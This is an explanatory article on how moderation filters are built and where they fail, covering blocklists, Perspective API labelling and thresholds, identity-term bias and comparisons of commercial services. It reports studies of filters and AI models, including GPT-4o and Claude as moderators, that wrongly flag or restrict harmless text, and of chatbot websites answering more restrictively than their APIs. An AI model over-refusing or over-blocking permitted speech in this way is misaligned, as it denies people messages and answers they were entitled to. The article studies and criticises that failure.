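Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers and language models, which made the same mistake less consistently than blocklists do. Classifying replies to hate speech by the toxicity score from Perspective, a Google service that rates comments, mislabelled 20% of them as hateful. OpenAI's GPT-4 mislabelled 8.9%. The researchers then explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step. Its error rate on the replies fell to 1.55%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell from 80% to about 78%.

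A filter could ignore anything inside quotation marks, but people writing online often leave them out. The marks also didn't help GPT-4 much. Among replies to hate speech, it wrongly flagged 28.6% of those with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote the harshest language word for word. They also warn that someone can pretend to mention an insult while really making it, so a filter that excused every quotation would excuse some abuse.

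### Which repairs fix which errors

Word-boundary rules require a match to begin and end where a word does. An exception list contains harmless words or phrases that the software should let through even though they contain a banned term. A context-reading model classifies the whole message.

| Error | Word boundaries | Exception list | Context-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned letters inside a word ("Scunthorpe") | Fix it | Fixes the words someone has added | Usually fixes it |
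| Word with two meanings ("breast") | Don't help | Fixes set phrases such as "breast cancer" | Often fixes it |
| Word quoted or discussed ("he called me an ass") | Don't help | Rarely helps | Often fixes it, especially with instructions |

Exception lists work well when the person who notices a mistake can edit them. In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, a town in New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name. Its filter matched words by sound, and "wh" is usually pronounced like "f" in Māori. The town fixed this by adding its name to the exceptions, but a business using Bedrock's profanity list can't add exceptions to it.

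Language models can fix more kinds of error. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared several models' labels for posts on the social network Bluesky with those of Bluesky's moderation service and two of the researchers. When deciding whether a post was rude, the models agreed with the service on 84% to 91% of posts, about as often as the human moderators agreed with one another (83% to 92%). Because the people disagreed on some posts, whether a label counts as a mistake sometimes depends on whose judgement is treated as correct.

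But a single word can still sway a model that reads the whole message. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that, in a collection labelled for hate speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly called 73% of the comments with an offensive term toxic, compared with 8% of those without one. In a collection of comments from news sites, the figures were 49% and 6%. The first gap may partly reflect a difference in definitions, because a comment full of swearing can be toxic without being hateful, but the second is still large. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found a similar weakness in Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, which often flagged slurs even when speakers had reclaimed them.

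### How many blocks are correct

A blocklist that mistakenly blocks only a small share of acceptable messages can still be wrong about most of what it blocks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.5% are abusive. If its blocklist catches 60% of the abusive messages and mistakenly blocks 1% of the acceptable ones, it blocks 3,000 abusive messages and 9,950 acceptable ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
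|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Acceptable messages | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| All messages | 12,950 | 987,050 | 1,000,000 |

Only 3,000 of the 12,950 blocks (23%) are correct. The list wrongly blocks only one in a hundred acceptable messages, but there are 199 acceptable messages for every abusive one, so wrong blocks outnumber correct ones by more than three to one.

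The same calculation works for any service. If *b* is the share of messages that are abusive, *c* the share of abusive messages the list catches, and *f* the share of acceptable messages it blocks, then:

share of blocks that are correct = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the provider cuts *f* from 1% to 0.1%, perhaps by replacing substring matching with whole-word matching, the list blocks only 995 acceptable messages. If it still catches 3,000 abusive ones, 75% of its blocks are correct. Catching more abuse would help much less. If the list caught all 5,000 abusive messages but *f* stayed at 1%, only 33% of its blocks would be correct.

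The share of blocks that are correct also depends on who uses the service. At a bank where only 0.05% of messages are abusive, the original list would block 300 messages correctly and 9,995 by mistake, so about 3% of its blocks would be correct. This assumes that the bank's customers trigger the list by accident as often as everyone else. At Virgin Money, a list containing "virgin" would have a far smaller share of correct blocks, because it would block customers who typed the bank's name.

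Overall accuracy hides how many of the blocks are wrong. The original list handles 98.8% of the million messages correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.5%, because only 0.5% of them should be blocked. A deployer needs to know what share of the blocks are correct, and can estimate it by reading a random sample of them. On Bedrock, the report-only setting can supply the sample.

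### What lists do well

Software can check every word of a message against thousands of list entries almost instantly, on an ordinary computer, at very little cost. A language model takes longer and costs more because it has to process the whole message. A service with millions of short messages might not filter them at all if it had to use a model.

Lists are also predictable. As long as the entries and matching rules stay the same, the same message gets the same result, and a deployer can test a new entry before using it. When a list blocks something, the software can identify the exact term responsible. A customer who learns that "virgin" caused the block can see the mistake and rephrase the question, whereas a violence score of 0.6 would help them much less. Deployers can only see which term matched if the provider reports it, as Bedrock does and Azure doesn't.

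For some terms, context hardly matters. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to reveal the code name of an unreleased product can put the name on a list and require a whole-word match. It doesn't need a model to judge the speaker's intentions, and it can add new names as projects start.

A deployer can also use a list to choose which messages to send to a model. In the example above, the model would check the 12,950 matches instead of all 1,000,000 messages, and could release many of the 9,950 acceptable ones. The 2,000 abusive messages that the list missed would never reach the model.

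## How category filters are defined, labelled and tuned

People make many of the decisions behind a category filter's scores. This is easy to overlook because the scores look like measurements and the filter, unlike a blocklist, has no entries that a person or program added. Someone defines the category and writes instructions for annotators, who label example texts. Engineers then train a model to predict those labels, and someone chooses the score threshold for blocking.

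Outsiders can follow most of these steps for Perspective API, the comment-scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and plans to close at the end of 2026. Perspective scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and separately for narrower attributes such as insults and threats. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw published more about Perspective than most companies do about their filters, so critics had more to examine. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, criticise it at length but warn that their criticisms don't make it worse than filters nobody can inspect.

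### From the definition to the instructions

Jigsaw wrote its own definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to "make someone leave a discussion". The second condition reflects the project's original aim, which was to stop abuse from driving people out of conversations. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Jigsaw also cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

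A comment must meet both conditions to be toxic under the public definition. Jigsaw gave its annotators a looser test, asking them to look for a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". An annotator could therefore label a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or its likely effect alone. The table applies both tests to four invented comments.

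| Comment | Rude? | Likely to drive someone away? | Toxic by the public definition? | Toxic by the annotators' test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get lost, you moron" (to a newcomer) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "That referee is a blind idiot" (among fans of one team) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Beginners may be happier on another forum" (to a beginner) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The match starts at three" | No | No | No | No |

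The model learned from the labels, not from the definition on the website. The filter could therefore block complaints about referees that a sports site's operators, having read the definition, expected it to allow.

The idea that toxic comments generally drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. A post may repel the people it insults but entertain others, so an annotator judging its effect has to decide which readers to imagine.

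Jigsaw defined each of the narrower attributes in only one sentence and didn't explain how they relate to toxicity as a whole. Many researchers used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. In one test on congressional tweets, no threshold brought Perspective's results close to human labels for incivility, and the best result was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A deployer that uses a toxicity filter to block hate speech has a similar problem, because a comment can be very rude without attacking anyone's race or religion.

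### Who labels the examples

Most of the labels for the main toxicity model came from workers on Crowdflower, a website where companies pay people for small online tasks. According to Rieder and Skop, the workers rated comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Their instructions included eight examples. At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label. Before starting, the workers took a test with "correct" answers, so whoever chose those answers had some influence over how the workers labelled comments.

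A second group of models came from 16 million comments, dating back to 2007, that the New York Times gave Jigsaw along with its moderators' decisions. The moderators had tagged rejected comments for their own use, long before anyone planned to train a model on them. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that the moderators would have used finer tags if they had known. They had simply tagged most rejected comments "inflammatory". The resulting models include one for comments that the Times would probably reject and another for "unsubstantial" comments. Other news outlets have used the first to promote better discussion, so the habits of Times moderators could affect commenters on another newspaper's site.

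Jigsaw did not say who the Crowdflower workers were. Hartmann and colleagues argue that without this information, Perspective's biases can be measured but not explained. If Perspective scores one group's harmless comments too high, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is the choice of annotators, their instructions or the comments they read. Jigsaw did release individual annotators' labels for another collection, Civil Comments, so researchers could see where annotators disagreed. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw thought weighting annotators' labels by expertise or background might improve accuracy, but left this for later work.

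Labels can vary considerably depending on who the annotators are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing not aimed at any group, and five were harmless posts in African American English. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

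The researchers used correlations, which run from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no connection, to measure how beliefs related to ratings. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist (−0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). People who thought hate speech did serious harm tended to rate them as more racist (0.53). The annotators' race mattered less. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 among white participants. A provider that published only its annotators' race would leave out the beliefs that were more closely related to the ratings in this study.

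Participants with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (0.25) but the prejudiced posts less offensive (−0.21), so the differences were not just a matter of some people being stricter than others. If a company trained a filter mainly on these participants' labels, lowering the threshold to catch more prejudice would also block more swearing.

The results for posts in African American English were weaker. In the first study, people with racist beliefs were only slightly more likely to rate these posts as racist (0.09), and Black and white participants did not clearly differ in how offensive they found them. In a second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated such posts as more offensive and more racist, though some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs.

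Sap and colleagues asked people for their own impressions without giving them a definition. Detailed instructions might have brought the ratings closer together, but Jigsaw's instructions also left much to personal judgement. In a small follow-up, the researchers compared Perspective's scores with the racism ratings for the prejudiced posts. The scores correlated a little more closely with the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other people (0.17). Both correlations are weak, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call the follow-up a pilot.

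Other surveys found that the choice of annotators matters. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) directly studied the effect of annotators' identities. Perspective API's research page lists the finding that identity significantly affects how people label comments about identity, so its team knew about the problem.

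The choice of annotators can decide a comment's label. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B would call a certain comment toxic. If a provider hires eight annotators from group B and two from group A, about three of the ten will call it toxic, and a majority vote will label it acceptable. With eight from group A and two from group B, about five will, and the comment could easily be labelled toxic, even though the comment, the instructions and people's opinions are the same. The model is then trained on a single label that doesn't record how close the vote was.

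### From labels to scores

Once it had the labels, Jigsaw trained neural networks to predict them from the words in a comment. At this stage, engineers decide what information the model gets. Perspective scores each comment by itself, so "you idiot" gets the same score between old friends as between strangers. It also reads only the first 501 characters, so an insult after that point would not affect the score. Hartmann and colleagues say Jigsaw's documentation omits this limit.

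Jigsaw also invited outside organisations to share collections of comments, and a website that disagreed with a score could send in a correction. By default, Jigsaw stored the comments that websites submitted for scoring. But Jigsaw decided how to use this material, and Rieder and Skop could find out little about how it put together new versions.

Jigsaw also chose the scale for the scores, adjusting them using a collection of comments in which half were toxic, a far larger share than on most websites. A score therefore means something different on those websites, even if the model works perfectly on the collection.

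Suppose the collection has 10,000 toxic and 10,000 acceptable comments, and 100 of them score 0.7. If 0.7 is a true probability, 70 of those 100 are toxic and 30 are acceptable, which is 0.7% of all the toxic comments and 0.3% of all the acceptable ones. Now take a news site with 100,000 comments, of which 2% are toxic. At the same rates, 14 of its 2,000 toxic comments and 294 of its 98,000 acceptable ones would score 0.7. Only 14 of those 308 comments, or about 4.5%, are toxic.

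In general, if *s* is the score and *b* is the share of a site's comments that are toxic, then:

probability that a comment with score *s* is toxic = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 10% toxic | 2% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 31% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% |

The formula assumes that the site's toxic and acceptable comments resemble those in Jigsaw's collection, which may not be true. A test on real messages also found that the scores were too high to read as probabilities. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) collected tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election, picked 1,000 spread evenly across Perspective's scores, and had five trained annotators label them using Jigsaw's public definition. A tweet scoring about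 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being labelled toxic by most of the annotators.

Those annotators disagreed widely. One found 12 toxic tweets among the 1,000 and another found 103, but all five judged toxicity to be much less likely than Perspective's scores implied. Perspective was much better at ranking the tweets, scoring 0.899 on the ranking scale that OpenAI uses for its accuracy figures, where 1 is perfect. A moderator could sensibly use the scores to decide which comments to read first, but would be wrong to assume that seven out of ten comments scoring 0.7 deserved removal.

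Jigsaw's documentation encouraged a different mistake. A developer on GitHub quoted it as explaining that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Such a score would measure how far readers agree about one comment and wouldn't depend on how many other comments on the site were toxic, whereas a score that Jigsaw has adjusted to a collection in which half the comments are toxic does. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the scores measure neither how many readers agree nor how severe a comment is.

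### Who picks the threshold

Deployers set a numerical threshold in Perspective, rather than choosing a named setting as they do in Bedrock. Jigsaw recommended a threshold of 0.8. According to Vidgen and colleagues, when Jigsaw updated its models, it adjusted the scores mainly to keep 0.8 useful as a cut-off. It didn't publish the full method. It also advised against using the scores to remove comments without human review, because the models would always make some mistakes.

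Websites often get Jigsaw's scores through another company. Coral, which makes commenting software for news sites, let each site set its own threshold but supplied a default of "0.8 or 80%". If 2% of a site's comments were toxic, the calculation above would give a comment scoring exactly 0.8 a 7.5% chance of being toxic, but an editor could easily take "80%" to mean that four out of five such comments are toxic.

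However, Coral's design made mistakes less harmful. A commenter whose text scored above the threshold got a warning and a chance to edit it. If the new version still scored too high, Coral held it for a moderator, who could publish it. A false positive therefore caused some irritation and a delay, whereas a bank customer whose question a chatbot blocks may have nobody to appeal to.

Small changes to a threshold can have large effects. In the British election tweets, the candidate Ivan Lewis received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7. A researcher could report five times as much abuse by choosing the lower threshold. The choice also changed when the abuse seemed to occur. Researchers often used 0.7 without explaining why, and some didn't report their threshold.

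### Public definitions and hidden cut-offs

Newer filters differ in which parts of this process are public. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses a public list of 14 hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops shared tests for AI. A working group of people from companies, universities, policy organisations and civil society wrote the list. *Policy Over Purpose* explains that the list's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". When Llama Guard 3 flags a text, it also outputs the category.

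People can use a public definition to contest a filter's decisions. If Llama Guard 3 flags a gay man's cheerful use of a reclaimed slur as hate, he can point out that he hasn't demeaned anyone, so the flag contradicts the filter's published definition. This won't unblock his message, because the model's decisions come from its training, but it shows that the mistake is in the model rather than the policy.

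OpenAI's published definition of hate is partly circular, because it covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on characteristics such as race, religion or caste. OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which its moderation endpoint flags content, so deployers who rely on the flag instead of setting their own thresholds don't know what cut-off they are using.

The research institute AllenAI sorted the training examples for its moderation model, WildGuard, into 13 kinds of harm but did not define the one that covers toxic language and hate speech. WildGuard outputs only yes or no, without a category, so someone whose request is flagged as harmful can't tell which rule they supposedly broke. With Google's ShieldGemma, by contrast, the deployer supplies the written policy along with the text.

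### The same sentences on seven systems

If providers define, label and tune their filters differently, the same sentence should get different results from different companies. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested this with more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They combined "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and often added a call to exclude or harm the group. They also wrote neutral and positive sentences to check for false positives. Because the phrases stayed the same from group to group, differences between groups in a system's scores had to come from how it treated the group's name.

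They compared Perspective, four general language models, and the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral. They asked the language models for a hate speech score without defining the term, and treated Perspective's toxicity score as a hate speech score. The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 on Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's endpoint.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the systems don't share a scale. A score of 0.5 could lead to a block on one and not on another. The differences between groups are stronger evidence. The table gives six systems' average scores for the same hostile phrases about two groups.

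| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the lowest score for "woke people" and the second highest for "Christians". A deployer therefore couldn't make the endpoint behave like DeepSeek by moving a single threshold, because it would need a lower threshold for the first group and a higher one for the second. The scores may differ because OpenAI's published definition mentions religion but not political attitudes. Across all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation (0.822) or race (0.786) scored higher on average than attacks on people with a particular interest, such as animal rights activists (0.500).

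Fasching and Lelkes also worked out the two endpoints' hidden cut-offs by comparing their scores with their yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's endpoint seemed to flag hate speech from about 0.40 and Mistral's from 0.629. Neither company had explained how it chose its cut-off. For the general language models, the score that went with a "yes" varied by group, so these models didn't apply one fixed cut-off. A fixed cut-off isn't necessarily fairer, because a group gets less protection if the model gives the same insult a lower score when it is aimed at that group.

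Some differences between the systems concerned what counts as hate speech. Mistral's endpoint gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. One deployer might want to block praise for the Klan, while another might think a hate speech filter should look for attacks. Either could defend that choice, but would need to know which kind of filter they were using. Scores also differed for sentences that called a group "great people" but used a slur for it. With slurs for Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and the OpenAI endpoint's from 0.018 to 0.142.

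The sentences came from English templates, while real abuse is more varied and often less direct. Companies have since replaced several of the models, so the exact scores are out of date. The study is more useful as evidence that vendors can differ widely than as a guide to which one to choose today.

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes complains that private companies decide what people may say online "without any consistent standard". A single standard wouldn't suit every product, because a children's game and a forum for crime novelists need different filters. The stronger complaint is that deployers can't find out how providers' filters differ without running their own tests.

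### The same company's model in two places

A single company may also apply more than one standard. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT in October 2025, submitting each one through both the public website and the API that developers use. They judged whether the website or the API answer was more restricted, counting warnings and evasive replies as well as refusals. Two of the researchers judged the answers together, and two AI models judged them separately.

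| Judge | Gemini: website more restricted | Gemini: API more restricted | ChatGPT: website more restricted | ChatGPT: API more restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

For both companies, all three judges found that the website was the more restricted version more often than the API was, but they disagreed so much about how often that the size of the difference is unclear. The researchers themselves counted a difference of two statements in a hundred for each company, which could easily be chance. Claude found a far larger gap, perhaps because it counted mild warnings that the people ignored. A developer who tests sensitive questions on the public website before building a product should still repeat them through the API, because customers will get that version.

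## Why naming a group can trigger a block

Fasching and Lelkes found that the same insult can score differently depending on which group it names. A group's name can also raise the score of a sentence that insults nobody. Researchers call words that name a group of people, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black", identity terms. Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences containing some of these terms, including "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the mistake to the classifier's training comments and tried to correct it in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017).

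### How a word becomes a warning sign

The classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 0.5% of all the comments but in 3% of the toxic ones. In a test set from the same pages, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had a similar share, this formula estimates how often a comment containing a given word was toxic:

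share of comments with the word that are toxic = (share of toxic comments with the word × 9.6%) / share of all comments with the word

For "gay", this is 3% × 9.6% / 0.5%, or about 58%. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for other words. The estimates are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that are toxic |
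|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A comment containing "gay" was about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment, so during training the classifier could predict the labels better by raising the score of any comment with that word. This shortcut worked on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where people often used the word as an insult, but it fails when someone uses the word to describe himself. The model could use context, but Dixon and colleagues argue that it had seen too few harmless uses to learn the difference. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so "I am a gay man" resembled them in length as well as vocabulary.

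This can happen even if the annotators label every comment correctly. Better instructions or a more varied group of annotators wouldn't have fixed it, because the problem was which comments Jigsaw had collected.

### Adding harmless examples

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentences with a gap for the group's name and filled the gap from a list of 51 identity terms. Half of the resulting 77,000 test sentences were harmless, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all [group]". A classifier that ignored the group's name would make mistakes equally often for every term.

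The researchers calculated the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flagged, for each term and for all the terms together. They then added up the differences:

total gap = sum, over all terms, of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for that term|

They did the same for false negatives. A total of zero would mean that the classifier treated every term alike.

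To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They added enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with that of the whole collection, and did this separately for texts of different lengths. Labelling each passage would have been expensive, so they assumed that encyclopedia articles weren't toxic. They checked 1,000 examples and found that 99.5% were harmless.

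They also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to check whether any extra text would have helped. Because results vary from one training run to the next, they trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Harmless uses of the terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap in false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Total gap in false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
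| Ranking score on ordinary comments (1 is perfect) | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Adding less than 4% to the training data reduced the gap in false positives by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The random passages didn't reduce the gap, so the improvement came from showing the classifier harmless uses of the terms. Most of the gap remained, however, and the method requires someone to list the affected terms in advance.

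Deployers can't make this repair themselves, because they can't retrain a provider's classifier. They can raise the threshold, but that lets through more abuse of every kind. They can also change what happens to flagged comments. Dixon and colleagues point out that a website that deletes everything above the threshold makes it harder to discuss being gay. If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

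### Swapping one word

Researchers can also look for this bias with the counterfactual test, in which they change only the word for the group in a neutral sentence and compare the scores. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) give an example in which toxicity classifiers labeled "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

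The result is a difference between two scores:

difference = score with the majority group's word − score with the minority group's word

A negative difference means the sentence scored higher when it named the minority. The table uses invented scores to show the calculation for "My neighbour is ___ and teaches chemistry".

| Word in the gap | Invented score | Difference | Blocked at a threshold of 0.5? | Blocked at a threshold of 0.3? |
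|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 0.12 | | No | No |
| gay | 0.55 | 0.12 − 0.55 = −0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| Christian | 0.15 | | No | No |
| Muslim | 0.38 | 0.15 − 0.38 = −0.23 | No | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks only the sentence about the gay neighbour. A deployer that lowers the threshold to 0.3 to catch more abuse will also block the sentence about the Muslim neighbour. Raising it to 0.6 lets all four sentences through, but the bias remains. If the speaker adds a mild complaint about the neighbour's loud music, the score of the "gay" version has to rise much less than the scores of the others before the filter blocks it.

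The tester only has to judge whether both versions of the sentence deserve the same score, not whether the sentence is toxic. A deployer can run the test on any service that returns scores, without knowing how the classifier works. If a service returns only a yes or no, the test detects a difference only if the threshold lies between the two scores.

The test also works with the names of individuals. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, report that "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would block the first and allow the second, though both express the same feeling.

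The test is fair only if the swap doesn't change the rest of the meaning. "He came out as gay" describes a familiar experience, while "He came out as straight" sounds like a joke, so a difference in their scores might not be bias. Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing short, plain sentences, which make the results easier to interpret but are less like real conversation.

Providers can use the same idea in training. Garg and colleagues tried hiding identity terms from the classifier, adding copies of training sentences with the terms swapped, and penalising the classifier for scoring swapped versions differently. They found that the first and third methods reduced the score differences without making the classifier less accurate overall. The methods had mixed effects on how equal error rates were across groups, so a classifier that passes the swap test may still treat groups unequally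 in real comments.

### Five commercial services in 2024

By 2018, researchers at Google and Jigsaw had published an explanation and several partial remedies. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether services available to businesses in 2024 still had the problem. It covered Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. The last three are general moderation services, separate from the filters that come with Bedrock, Gemini and Azure's AI models.

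Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries to the five services. They used four collections of texts that other researchers had labelled, balanced so that half the texts were hateful or toxic. The table gives the results for 50,000 comments from Civil Comments, the collection that Jigsaw released.

| Service | Acceptable comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
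|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language API | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service missed very little, but it flagged more than half of the acceptable comments. On a website where 2% of comments were toxic, only about 8% of the comments flagged by a filter with the error rates of OpenAI's endpoint would be toxic.

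Perspective's low false positive rate may make it look more accurate than it is, because Jigsaw built the classifier and also published the test comments. On HateXplain, a collection of shorter posts, Perspective flagged 42.3% of the acceptable texts. The other services' rates there ranged from 41.1% for OpenAI to 76.8% for Google.

Google's most extreme result came from ToxiGen, a dataset written partly by an AI model. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were hateful. Even if it caught all 200 hateful texts, it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones. A deployer relying on these flags would have blocked almost any mention of Jewish people, and the flags would have been nearly useless for finding antisemitism. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen to be cautious because it expected human moderators to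 check the results. In its documentation, Google tells customers not to depend on the scores for accuracy.

Texts about a group may be harder to classify for reasons other than the group's name, so high error rates for these texts don't prove that the name caused the errors. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran the swap test with 34 pairs of words. They used 25,738 pairs of short sentences based on Dixon's templates and 9,190 pairs based on posts from HateXplain.

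Most minority terms scored higher than the majority terms. The difference was most consistent for LGBTQ+ terms, which scored higher on every service. Sentences with "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than the same sentences with the majority term, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above 0.5. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias overall. Amazon's service showed the largest bias in the swap test, against terms for Muslims and Jews, even though it was among the most accurate in the first experiment.

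The differences were generally larger in neutral sentences than in hateful ones. A sentence with an open insult already scores close to 1, so the group's name can't raise the score much further. As a result, this bias mainly affects people who aren't insulting anyone.

Some minority terms had the opposite result. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than terms for white people. Averaged across all five services, the example sentences "Being Asian is fun" and "Being White is fun" scored 0.21 and 0.33. Hartmann and colleagues think the training data may contain too few attacks on Asian and Latino people for the classifiers to associate these words with abuse. This would be the reverse of what happened with "gay" on Wikipedia.

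Among the HateXplain posts the researchers used for the swap test, 97% of those with a term for Muslims or Islam had been labelled toxic. A classifier trained on similar posts could easily learn the same kind of association, because it would have almost no examples of people discussing their faith or their plans for Ramadan.

The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a mistake by hiding words and measuring how the score changed. "Gay", "Muslim", "Chinese" and "Christians" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. For Google's service, 26 of the 50 groups of words that contributed most were identity terms. Words associated with a group, such as "Israeli", could have the same effect, so a provider that corrected only the obvious identity terms would not fix all of these mistakes.

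### Film plots, men and religion

People also ask AI models to write stories, and a story can contain violence or cruelty without being abusive. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filters were more likely to block harmless texts about some groups than others. It compared Google's service, OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude, which was instructed to act as a moderator.

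The researchers used seven collections of text, containing about 544,000 comments and other short texts and about 24,000 texts closer to what people use AI to write. The second group included summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers used age ratings to label these summaries instead of paying people to do it. They assumed that a plot summary should pass the filter if the film was suitable for 13-year-olds. This is a sensible way to find false positives because a plot summary is usually milder than the film.

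They sorted the texts into nine groups: men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT and disability. For the services that return a yes or no, they measured each group's disadvantage as a ratio:

suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

A ratio of 2 means the filter wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts in general. For Perspective and Google, which return only scores, the researchers compared typical scores for acceptable texts instead. The table shows the group with the highest ratio on each service.

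| Service | Comments and other short texts | Film and TV summaries and other AI-related texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude with moderation instructions | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Perspective | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |

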